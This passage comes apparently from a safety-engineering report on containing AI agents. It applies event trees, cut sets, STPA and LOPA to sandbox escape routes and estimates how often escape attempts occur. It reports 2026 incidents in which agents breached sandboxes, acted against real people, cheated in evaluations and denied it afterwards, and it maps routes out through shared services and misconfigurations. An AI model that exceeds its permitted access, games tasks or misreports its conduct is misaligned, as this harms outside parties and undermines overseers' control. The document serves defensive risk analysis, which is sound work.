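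The perimeter costs much less per run and covers more routes. Once the developer has split the package service, the perimeter is in four of the six cut sets in the table, while the sandbox is in only two. Making the perimeter ten times less likely to fail would make those four routes ten times rarer, while the same improvement to the sandbox would help with only the direct route and the password. Neither improvement would help with the researcher's laptop. The simplest remedy there is to run agents' code only on machines without internet access.

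On these figures, the perimeter looks like the best place to spend money, but perimeters tend to deteriorate in a way that sandboxes do not. Each team that needs an outside connection asks for an exception. Each exception may be reasonable by itself, but twenty exceptions create twenty routes on which the perimeter no longer acts as a barrier. A developer should therefore spend money on removing exceptions before strengthening the perimeter.

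### Physical disconnection

Safety engineers credit a barrier with the reduction in frequency that they can justify with evidence. Some routes need a larger reduction than they could justify for a software barrier. In the extreme case, the package service would have to resist all but 1 in 200 million attempts, and no realistic amount of testing could show that it does. For such routes, the developer can add independent barriers, reduce the number of risky runs, or remove the cable.

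Removing the cable eliminates every cut set that depends on it, including those involving undiscovered flaws, but it is burdensome for a large developer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would require research teams at data centres around the world, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026). He questioned whether the added security would justify the cost.

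Adler's objection is strongest against disconnecting every run. In the example, the developer could disconnect only the 200 yearly tests of hacking ability, which are probably its riskiest runs, and keep the other 199,800 behind logical barriers. It would need one staffed site with its own computers and a copy of the model, and it would also have to protect that copy from theft. Developers that train their most capable models with the same tools and freedom as in the tests would not gain much from this, because those training runs would be just as dangerous.

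A disconnected agent can still practise using the web if the developer copies web pages into the facility. But the copies go out of date, and the agent can't use them to learn how a live service responds to its actions. According to IANS, OpenAI considers live connections useful for teaching models to browse, but thinks they also give a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect outside systems.

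### Where OpenAI and AISI put their barriers

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. By 18 August it had required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them). OpenAI says the effort caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads had still not moved to the new environments.

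The most important change was that OpenAI designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is the two-member requirement for cut sets, but stricter than the version in the example because it also protects the boundaries between internal zones. The package service with its own internet connection would not meet this requirement.

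The rule's wording leaves a gap, because a misconfiguration is not obviously a "compromise" of a workload or service. The model that got out of its offline training environment in September exploited a misconfiguration, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI had only started to implement its stronger requirements in August, so the breach does not prove that the finished design was unsound. But a developer that adopts a similar rule should count configuration mistakes among the single failures that must not open a path to the outside.

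OpenAI paused frontier training on 20 September and restarted it on 1 October with a stronger containment architecture. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents can use browsers, computer tools and code environments, but only inside an environment with no live internet connection. They may communicate only with authorised agents.

Attempts in the event tree are no longer independent if agents can talk to each other, because an agent that has already defeated its sandbox could help the others. The map should therefore include connections between runs as well as to the outside. OpenAI's red-team agents found an unintended connection.

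The offline environment is not physically disconnected. Business Standard reported that OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and these lead to the kind of shared services that shorten an escalation path. Keeping a few connections is defensible, because engineers can hardly run a large cluster without knowing whether it works. But "no internet access" describes what the agents may use, and an analyst also has to ask what the services around them can reach.

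In November, OpenAI explained that it relies on different protections as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As models gain broader access, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. An agent doing practical work for employees needs connections that a training run doesn't, so fewer barriers separate it from the outside. Its escape frequency therefore depends more on how often it tries to escape.

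This is a sensible way to allocate effort, since an agent without access to anything is useless at work. But it leaves the barriers thinnest where the developer relies most on its judgement of the model. The yearly limit also covers all the stages together, so a developer that uses up the whole 0.001 in training has none left for the agents its employees run.

AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker in a cyber evaluation. In an incident it reported in August, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Under the route-finding method, the way out had a length of 0, meaning no barrier had to fail. Instructions to stay within the task do not change that length. The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a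 model's built-in safeguards.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work around the start of October, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. Tighter controls put a barrier on a route that had none, while redesigning an evaluation can remove the need for the route. However, a test with fewer connections may understate what a model could do with more.

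OpenAI and AISI worked out these layouts largely after their own incidents. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, without imposing requirements on developers. Until such standards exist, each developer defines its own zones.

### Bow-ties, adapted risk assessment and STPA

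A bow-tie diagram is another way to find and describe pathways, besides event trees and cut sets. It puts one event in the middle, such as an agent gaining control of something outside its sandbox. The causes, such as a badly designed task that rewards cheating, are on the left, with the barriers that should prevent the event. The possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit them. The left side resembles a simple fault tree and the right side a simple event tree.

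A bow-tie diagram is better for explaining an analysis than for doing one. Staff can read it without training, and a manager can write the name of a responsible person next to each barrier. But the same package service may appear on several lines as if it were several barriers, so the diagram can hide the dependence that cut sets reveal.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach that nuclear analysts used in the Reactor Safety Study. Assessors start with a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace how each of these could lead to harm, working in both directions along the chain of causes, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines their estimates into a report card.

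This approach uses broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because historical data are scarce or absent. Bands are more honest than precise figures without evidence, but they can be too wide to show whether a facility meets its limit. If five pathways each fall between 0.0001 and 0.001 escapes a year, their total is between 0.0005 and 0.005, which is anywhere from half the limit of 0.001 to five times it. The approach is most useful for analysing what happens to society after an escape, which the event tree omits.

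System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) asks a different question. It treats a facility as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that act on a process and receive feedback from it. The analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every part works as its designers intended. For permitting connections and stopping runs in the example facility, these might include:

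| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | Engineers leave a connection open after the project that needed it has ended |
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | An engineer approves internet access for a service without knowing that runs can send it data |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff attach a service to the runs before its network filter is ready |
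| It ends too soon or lasts too long | An emergency stop halts the runs but leaves the shared service going |

In the second row, the sandbox, the virtual machine, the perimeter and the service all work as configured, so an event tree that branches only on whether each barrier works would miss the problem. An analyst using STPA finds it by examining what the engineer knew when approving the connection.

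*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA and two related methods to a generic developer that uses AI agents for its own coding. It rejects event trees, fault trees and bow-ties for this purpose because they trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and miss harmful interactions. These methods also assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually. The paper adds that numerical risk models have little basis, because there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps and no catastrophic case has occurred.

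These objections are weaker for containment than for loss of control in general. An escape has to cross identifiable boundaries, the initiating event is defined, and the first known escapes occurred in 2026. The objection about interactions still applies. For example, an event tree can include the package service route once someone has noticed it, but drawing the tree is unlikely to reveal it.

The paper finds that developers' published documents name the mechanisms that enforce limits, such as sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands, but don't specify who writes the policy that each mechanism enforces. Code review, the only later check, covers individual changes but not their combined effect. A perimeter can therefore accumulate twenty reasonable exceptions without anyone deciding to allow that many. The published documents also identify a controller that can expand an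 AI system's deployment but none that can contract it, though the paper acknowledges that companies may have such people without saying so.

STPA doesn't rank its findings by importance or produce a frequency to compare with a limit. It also relies heavily on judgement, and according to the paper, other analysts would probably produce a different set of hazards from the same documents. A developer would do well to use STPA first, to find routes and faulty procedures, and then put those routes into cut sets and event trees.

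### Pathways that nobody has listed

The most serious objection to this approach is that the map will be incomplete. The problem is worse for an AI agent than for a chemical plant, because an agent, unlike a gas, can look for a way out. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems can generate new failure paths that standard diagrams of event sequences don't capture.

Cut sets offer no protection against overlooked pathways, because they are complete only for the diagram that the analyst drew. A bow-tie diagram has the same limitation, although people from different departments who discuss one together often find causes that a specialist would miss. The adapted risk assessment offers more protection, because its taxonomy forces assessors to consider hazards they would not have thought of, and it recommends an ample buffer for risks that no one can foresee. STPA can uncover pathways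 in which no part fails, but only among the controllers and connections that the analyst has included.

The example reserves 0.0001 escapes a year as a buffer for unlisted pathways. That figure is a guess, and it is demanding because a single escape through an unlisted pathway would use up 10,000 years of the reserve. OpenAI's breach of September 2026 occurred in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, which suggests that unlisted pathways could easily contribute more escapes than the listed ones.

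The developer can reduce this problem by drawing the map from the network's live configuration instead of the design documents, and by redrawing it after every change. It can also set the perimeter to block everything not expressly permitted, so that a route nobody considered is closed unless a mistake opens it.

Analysts can also check their list of escalation pathways by working backward from the outside of the building. They can never be sure they have listed every route through a large facility's software, but there are few enough ways through the building's wall to count. Whatever an agent does inside, it has to leave through a cable, a radio link, a person or an object that someone carries. An inspector can follow every cable that leaves the building and find out what is at each end. At Pirbright, this would have meant listing everything that left the site, including waste water and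 the mud on vehicles.

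## Estimating how often escape attempts begin

The pathway map shows how an agent could get out, but the escape frequency also depends on f, the number of sustained attempts that begin each year. Offshore analysts take the equivalent figure from decades of leak records. No AI developer appears to have published a yearly count of escape attempts, so analysts have to estimate f from reviewed runs, near misses, other models and expert judgement, and recognise when none of these is good enough.

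### What counts as an attempt

Suppose the developer in the worked example picks 10,000 of its 200,000 yearly runs at random and has reviewers read the full record of each. The reviewers need a definition of an escape attempt that two people would apply in the same way. They could count a run if the agent kept trying to reach something outside its sandbox after a refusal. The random choice matters because runs that a monitor had already flagged would contain far more attempts than the rest.

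The number of escape attempts can depend entirely on how an attempt is defined. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, but no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. An analyst would therefore count 10 events if harmful use of a permitted connection qualifies, but none if an agent must try to get through a barrier.

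A broader definition gives higher figures. In other AISI cyber evaluations, every model sometimes cheated, taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Much of that cheating probably had nothing to do with leaving the test environment, so 12.6% of 200,000 runs would be a poor estimate of f.

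An agent can also reach outside systems without trying to escape. OpenAI (2026) described tests by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the models were told they had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. One model broke into a real website that it apparently took for part of the exercise. Anthropic reported the same kind of misconfiguration in tests of its Claude models. The frequency of these events depends on how often engineers misconfigure a network. They need their own event tree, because even a perfect estimate of f would not include them.

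### When reviewers find no attempts

If the reviewers find nothing in 10,000 runs, the true rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. Let p be the chance that a run contains an attempt. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

p ≤ 3 / n

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 60 attempts a year at the example facility. For AISI's 122 runs without an attempt on the sandbox, the bound is about 2.5%, which would allow nearly 5,000 attempts a year. To show fewer than one attempt a year, a developer would need 600,000 clean runs, three times the facility's yearly total.

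The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. It rules out only the rates above it, so a test with no attempts produces an alarming figure if the test is small.

The bound also assumes that the reviewers would recognise every attempt. If they catch only a fraction d, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). Reviewers who miss half the attempts can rule out only rates above 6 in 10,000, or 120 attempts a year. The developer can measure d by hiding records of staged attempts among the real records and calculating the fraction that the reviewers find. Asking the agents is less reliable, since Axios reports that models often failed to admit cheating when AISI questioned them afterwards.

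### When they find a few

Now suppose the reviewers find attempts in 3 of the 10,000 runs. Simple division gives 60 attempts a year, but with so few events, chance could easily have produced one or six instead of three. Bayesian updating takes this into account. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to every possible rate before the review, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each rate predicts the findings. The usual prior for yes-or-no data is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k attempts in n runs, the mean of the adjusted distribution is:

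(k + a) / (n + a + b)

The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when the analyst has no earlier information, sets both a and b to ½. This has the same effect as adding half an attempt and half a clean run to the data. The mean is then 3.5 / 10,001, or 0.00035 per run, which gives about 70 attempts a year at 200,000 runs. The 5th percentile of the distribution is about 22 a year and the 95th is about 141. The rest of the worked example uses 70 attempts a year, with 141 as the cautious value.

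| Result of the review | Mean attempts per year | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10,000 runs | 10 | 38 |
| 3 in 10,000 runs | 70 | 141 |
| 3 in 10,000 runs, then 0 in another 10,000 | 35 | 70 |
| 30 in 100,000 runs | 61 | 80 |

The mean in the first row comes entirely from the half attempt in the prior. With little or no data, the choice of prior determines the estimate, and another equally reasonable prior would give a different one.

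Updating fails more seriously when the system changes, because the old data pull the estimate toward the old system's rate. Suppose the developer replaces its model and finds 4 attempts in the new model's first 1,000 runs. If the analyst adds these to the earlier 3 in 10,000, the estimate is 136 attempts a year, while the new runs alone give about 900. If the new model behaves differently, the combined estimate is much too low, and the analyst could not tell this from the formula.

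### Borrowing from similar systems

One remedy is to give the old data less weight. If the earlier system had k₀ attempts in n₀ runs and the analyst counts each of those runs as a fraction w of a new one, the estimate becomes:

(k + w × k₀ + ½) / (n + w × n₀ + 1)

With full weight (w = 1), the answer is again 136 attempts a year. A weight of 0.1 gives 480, and a weight of zero gives 900. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how similar the two models are, which the analyst has to judge without a measurement. *System Initiating Event Frequency Estimation using Uncertain Data*, a reactor safety paper by Vedros, builds a prior for a new safety system that has no directly applicable data. The method uses data from related equipment, accounts for how appropriate each source is, and carries the uncertainty through to the result. The analyst still has to judge how appropriate each source is,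 but the method makes that judgement explicit.

Reactors had fewer than 200 years of combined service at the time of the Reactor Safety Study, so the study based its pipe-break frequencies mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length, according to the NRC. The regulator's later estimates were generally much lower. Pipelines had the most comprehensive records, but those records were apparently a poor guide to pipe breaks in reactors.

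Pooling can also hide differences between systems that someone tested side by side. AISI's evaluation included seven models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 10 runs divide as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
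| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The pooled rate of 8% describes none of the models well. It is far too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others, although 44 runs without an escape attempt are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Nine linked runs provide less evidence about the rate than nine independent ones would, so a formula that assumes independence will give too narrow a range.

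### Counting precursors

Precursors offer another way to estimate f. If agents breach the sandbox N times a year and the sandbox fails in a fraction s of attempts, then:

f = N / s

Two breaches a year and a sandbox that fails 1 time in 100 imply 200 attempts a year. But the sandbox's reliability, s, is rarely known any better than the frequency of attempts, f, so the same equation is more useful as a check on the sandbox. If the review of runs suggests 70 attempts a year and staff see two breaches, the sandbox is failing about 1 time in 35, whatever its rating. Two breaches are too few to set a new rating, but a mismatch with the current one is a reason to investigate.

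An analyst can also leave f out and multiply the yearly number of precursors by the chance that the remaining barriers fail. That removes one uncertain number, but only if staff notice and record the precursors.

OpenAI saw warning signs before its July 2026 incident but did not prevent it. According to Axios, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and staff who received a monitoring alert on 27 June decided the evaluation could continue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the outside breach to 11 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says the entry occurred on 9 July and the breach originated on 7 May. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified the activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

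Whichever date is used, OpenAI had about six weeks between its team's first observation and the outside breach. A developer that counts precursors should therefore decide in advance how many will make it stop the runs, so that the decision is not left to whoever is on call.

Precursors also mainly predict events with the same cause. Many of the experts whom the NRC consulted about reactor pipes thought that the number of cracks and leaks was a good indicator of the risk of a break from the same type of damage. By the same reasoning, breaches of the sandbox are good evidence about attempts on the sandbox but very weak evidence about attempts on a logging service.

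### Asking experts about an event that has never happened

American containments are designed around the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, an accident that has never happened in a commercial reactor. Its frequency therefore cannot be estimated directly from operating records, and models of how cracks grow were too complex to settle the matter, so the NRC asked a panel of 12 experts. The resulting NRC report, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008), is one of the most thorough examples of estimating the frequency of an initiating event that nobody has seen.

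The NRC's staff first tested the exercise on colleagues. The panel then met, divided the problem into parts such as pipe systems, materials and types of damage, and practised turning judgements into numbers. A few members calculated break frequencies for well-defined base cases. For most of the remaining questions, the panellists estimated ratios, such as how much more often one kind of pipe would break than the pipe in a base case. People find such comparisons easier than directly estimating a frequency such as 1 in 100 million.

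For each ratio, each expert gave a median estimate, a lower bound with a 5% chance that the true value was below it, and an upper bound with a 5% chance that the true value was above it. The experts prepared their answers separately, explained them in day-long individual interviews, and could revise them after a final meeting. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the staff widened the ranges of those who had given the narrowest ones. They combined the panel's answers with a geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so keeps one extreme answer from dominating.

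These are the results for pressurised water reactors after an average of 25 years in operation:

| Size of break, at least | 5th percentile, per million reactor-years | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 690 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 3 inches | 0.21 | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.014 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 14 inches | 0.00041 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 inches | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

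The 95th percentile is 33 times the 5th for the smallest breaks and about 2,300 times for the largest. The experts reasoned from records of cracks, leaks and small breaks, and their uncertainty grew as they moved further from those records. The staff could compare only the smallest category with experience, and the panel's mean for it was about twice the observed frequency. The NRC attributes this difference to the panel's concern about a type of corrosion cracking. The agreement is encouraging, but it only weakly supports the figure in the last row, which is about 250,000 times smaller.

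The NRC wanted the estimates in order to decide whether it could base emergency cooling rules on a smaller pipe break. The answer depends on whether the designer uses the median, the mean or the 95th percentile. With an illustrative cut-off of 10 breaks per million reactor-years, the median is already below the cut-off for 3-inch breaks, but the mean and the 95th percentile are below it only at 7 inches. A designer who used the median would therefore design for a much smaller break than one who used the mean.

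How the answers were combined made an even bigger difference. Arithmetic averaging gives high answers much more influence than the geometric mean does, so it can produce far higher means and 95th percentiles. The NRC therefore did not recommend any single set of figures for all uses. When its staff chose a "transition break size" (the size at which requirements would change) for a proposed rule, they looked at the whole range of results instead of only the summary table.

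Design requirements have been slow to reflect these estimates. The panel's mean for the largest break was about 1 in 34 million reactor-years, but eighteen years later that break was still a design-basis accident. NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009) proposed to let operators choose an alternative to the existing requirements. In November 2025 the NRC was still asking for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025), which would allow staff to treat breaks in certain places as beyond the design basis. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) called the requirements overly conservative and recommended removing the largest break from the design basis through a formal rule change rather than case-by-case exemptions.

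An AI developer could copy the procedure, using the rate from its reviewed runs as the base case. It might ask three experts how many times more often the next model will attempt to escape. If they answer 1, 5 and 100, the geometric mean is about 8 and the arithmetic mean about 35. With a base rate of 70 attempts a year, the next model would make roughly 560 attempts a year by the first method or 2,500 by the second. The developer should choose the averaging method before it sees the answers, or it will be tempted to pick the more convenient result.

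Such a panel would be weaker for AI than for pipes. Steel in an old reactor behaves much as it did the year before, and the NRC's panel expected the frequencies it estimated to change little over the following 15 years. An AI panel would have to forecast the behavior of a model that may not exist yet, using a few reviews of models that developers are about to replace.

### Extrapolating from repeated trials

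Large deployments can bring out behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour before it occurred. They give a model the same prompt many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, instead of recording only whether one answer was bad. A prompt that gets only harmless answers in a short test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

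The researchers then look at the riskiest prompt among n. If p is the chance that this prompt causes the behaviour, they find that −log p often falls as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 tasks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an escape attempt, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. −log p has dropped by a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with each tenfold increase in tasks, the riskiest of 10,000 tasks will have a chance of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 50. The researchers fit this power law to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

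The forecasts worked fairly well. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict misuse of a model across 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's weights elsewhere. The average error in the predicted highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

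Those experiments used short answers from older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AISI's 2026 evaluation, each agent worked through many steps on its own, so hundreds of repeats of each task would cost far more. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choice on a multiple-choice question may not match what it does in more open-ended situations. They drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they tested their method only on extrapolating from a few runs to many runs of the same kind.

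### Working with a range

When the analyst can't justify a single value for each input, they can use ranges and calculate the lowest and highest results. Suppose the facility will make between 150,000 and 300,000 runs next year, the rate is between 0.00011 and 0.0007 (the 5th and 95th percentiles from the review), and reviewers catch between half and all of the attempts. The low end is 150,000 × 0.00011, or about 16 attempts. The high end is 300,000 × 0.0007 / 0.5, or about 420.

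This range is probably too wide for the inputs it covers, because all of them would have to be at their worst at once to produce 420. It can also be too narrow, because it leaves out anything the analyst did not think to vary, such as a new model. People often take the middle of a range, here about 220, as the best estimate, but nothing in the calculation supports that.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how Bayesian updating can refine a risk estimate as results arrive from benchmarks, red-team exercises and incidents. A developer could start with a wide range for how often escape attempts begin and narrow it only when its own reviewed runs justify it.

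### Why a measured rate may not transfer

A measured rate of escape attempts applies to the conditions of the test that produced it. In AISI's test, the agents had a hard task, open internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. They had no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI says these conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

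The rate is very probably lower with normal safeguards, but a large reduction can still leave many events. If the safeguards made unsanctioned action 100 times rarer, AISI's 8% would become 0.08%, or about 160 runs in 200,000. A developer would need evidence from its own settings before it assumed a reduction of that size.

An agent's beliefs about its situation also complicate the comparison. AISI is not certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If an agent attacks only because it thinks the target is fictional, the test overstates the risk in real work, but the test understates that risk if the agent behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. An analyst who doesn't know what the agent believed can't tell which way to correct the result.

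The rate of attempts can also vary by type of task. The example facility runs 200 tests of hacking ability a year, so a random sample of 10,000 runs would include only about 10 of them. Even if none of the 10 contained an attempt, the true rate in such tests could be above 20%. The developer should review all 200 separately instead of assuming that they have the average rate of 0.00035.

The rate may also change for a single model. Axios reports that during one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly probed their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after using unintended methods. Rewarding such behaviour can make it more common, an effect that has no equivalent for gas leaks on a platform. If it does, a review from the first week of training would understate the rate in the last week.

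Experience with older models can also create false confidence. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations, and acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A developer can guard against this by specifying which changes make each estimate expire. The estimate of 70 attempts a year would expire when the developer changes the model, tools, safeguards or type of task, and the developer would then have to conduct a new review to replace it.

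### When to assume that an attempt will happen

Reading more records of the current model adds little once the uncertainty about the next model is much larger than the uncertainty in the count. In the worked example, reading 100,000 records instead of 10,000 lowers the cautious value from 141 to about 80 attempts a year if the rate stays the same, but in AISI's evaluation, the share of runs with unsanctioned action differed by a factor of seven between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

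At that point the developer can assume that an attempt occurs. It should do the same for a new model without reviewed runs, for a type of task that the sample barely covers, and whenever the plausible range is so wide that its ends would lead to different barriers. Nuclear regulators have long worked this way. Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the American standards for emergency cooling are based on the assumption that a loss-of-coolant accident has occurred. AISI now similarly advises AI evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit.

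The mild form of the assumption is that one attempt occurs, as in the conditional benchmark for reactor containments. The severe form is that every run contains an attempt, which makes f 200,000, almost 2,900 times the estimate of 70. The severe form does not depend on the estimate of f, but it may require barriers that nobody can build or test.

The developer can use both approaches in the same facility. It could assume an escape attempt in each of the 200 hacking tests, where the evidence is thinnest and the agents are most dangerous, and keep the measured rate for routine coding runs as long as the model stays the same. The developer would then bear the expense of the severe assumption for only a thousandth of the runs.

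A drawback of a fixed assumption is that the developer gets no credit for making attempts rarer. If f stays at 200,000, better training or clearer tasks appear to achieve nothing. The developer should therefore keep counting attempts even where the design doesn't use the count, since a sudden rise would be a reason to stop the runs.

Assuming an attempt also leaves open how skilled and persistent it will be, which physical security specifies separately through a design basis threat.

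## Calculating how strong each barrier must be

The example facility may have at most 0.001 escapes a year, and its reviewed runs suggest about 70 escape attempts a year. Chemical engineers use two such figures in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to calculate how strong a plant's barriers must be in total. Sharing that total among three barriers takes one line of arithmetic, but establishing whether the barriers can fail together is much harder. In the example, the escape frequency differs about fortyfold depending on whether they can.

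### Layer of protection analysis

AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces the method to a 1997 conference that led to a book in 2001. Operators of British fuel depots took it up after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, which began when a petrol tank overflowed. The formula in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written after the explosion, is in words:

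frequency of harm = initiating frequency × enabling conditions × PFD of each barrier × conditional modifiers

An enabling condition is something that must already be true for a release to happen, such as a tank being nearly full. A conditional modifier is the chance that a release goes on to cause harm, for example because the vapour ignites. AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* places enabling conditions before the release and conditional modifiers after it. The analyst does the calculation for every initiating event, adds up the results and compares the sum with the target. If the sum exceeds the target, dividing the target by the sum gives the probability of failure on demand (PFD) one more barrier would need.

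*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 such studies for HSE. In one of them, initiating events occurred 0.067 times a year, the conditional modifiers came to 0.012, and an alarm with an operator's response had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.19. Multiplying the three gives 0.00015 a year. The company's target was 1 in a million a year, so a new automatic shutdown system needed a PFD of 0.0065 or less, about 1 in 150.

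The example facility needs no conditional modifiers, because its limit applies to the escape itself and not to any harm that follows. In its simplest version, the only way out is through the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network perimeter. The combined PFD of those three barriers can be at most:

0.001 / 70 = 0.000014, or 1 in 70,000

If all three barriers are equally strong, each may fail about 1 time in 41. But a sandbox that fails 1 time in 10, a virtual machine that fails 1 time in 70 and a perimeter that fails 1 time in 100 give the same product, so the developer can choose whichever combination is cheapest.

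This allots the entire yearly limit to one route. If the facility had five routes and allotted 0.00018 escapes a year to this one, the barriers could fail at most 1 time in 390,000.

### When a barrier earns credit

The multiplication is only valid for barriers that qualify. Under the fuel storage guidance, a barrier has to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a barrier must detect the problem, determine what to do, and act in time, without help from any other barrier. A separate high-level alarm on a tank does not qualify by itself, since somebody still has to close a valve. Nor does a log of agents' actions that staff read the next morning. The guidance treats such incomplete measures as improvements to another barrier, and it gives no credit for occasional, unplanned checks. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, also requires a barrier to be specific, meaning that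 it addresses the particular hazard under study.

A barrier must be independent of the initiating event as well as of the other barriers. An alarm that relies on a tank gauge gives no protection if the accident began with that gauge sticking. For the same reason, an agent's training to stay within its assigned environment can't count as a barrier in this calculation, because the initiating event is an agent trying to leave despite that training. The training is counted earlier, where it lowers the number of attempts.

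The simplest form of LOPA counts two barriers that share any component as one. For example, if one password opened both the virtual machines and the perimeter, the analyst would count two barriers instead of three. If each had a PFD of 0.05, the result would be 70 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.175 escapes a year. A more detailed LOPA accepts "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to examine how each part could fail, which makes the method much less simple.

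A barrier is auditable if someone can confirm that it still performs as it did when the analyst rated it. The guidance includes questions about how the barrier's performance could degrade, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that the checks were rigorous. Perimeters that accumulate exceptions are obvious candidates for these checks.

The guidance also limits the credit for some barriers to a tenfold reduction in frequency. This limit applies to alarms that run through the plant's ordinary control system and to any instrumented protection that does not comply with IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems. The standard doesn't allow more credit even if a detailed analysis produces a lower PFD. Chambers and colleagues found several studies that claimed more than the limit.

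No equivalent standard exists for sandboxes. If a developer adopted the same cap, the three barriers would allow 70 × 0.1³, or 0.07, escapes a year, and the developer would need five barriers to get below 0.001. The cap is a reasonable default for a barrier whose strength nobody has demonstrated, though it may look excessive for software written by competent engineers.

### Safety integrity levels

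Engineers usually specify the PFD of an automatic safety system as a safety integrity level (SIL). PR electronics, an equipment manufacturer, lists the bands in IEC 61511, which match those in the general standard IEC 61508:

| Level | PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per million hours, for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 |
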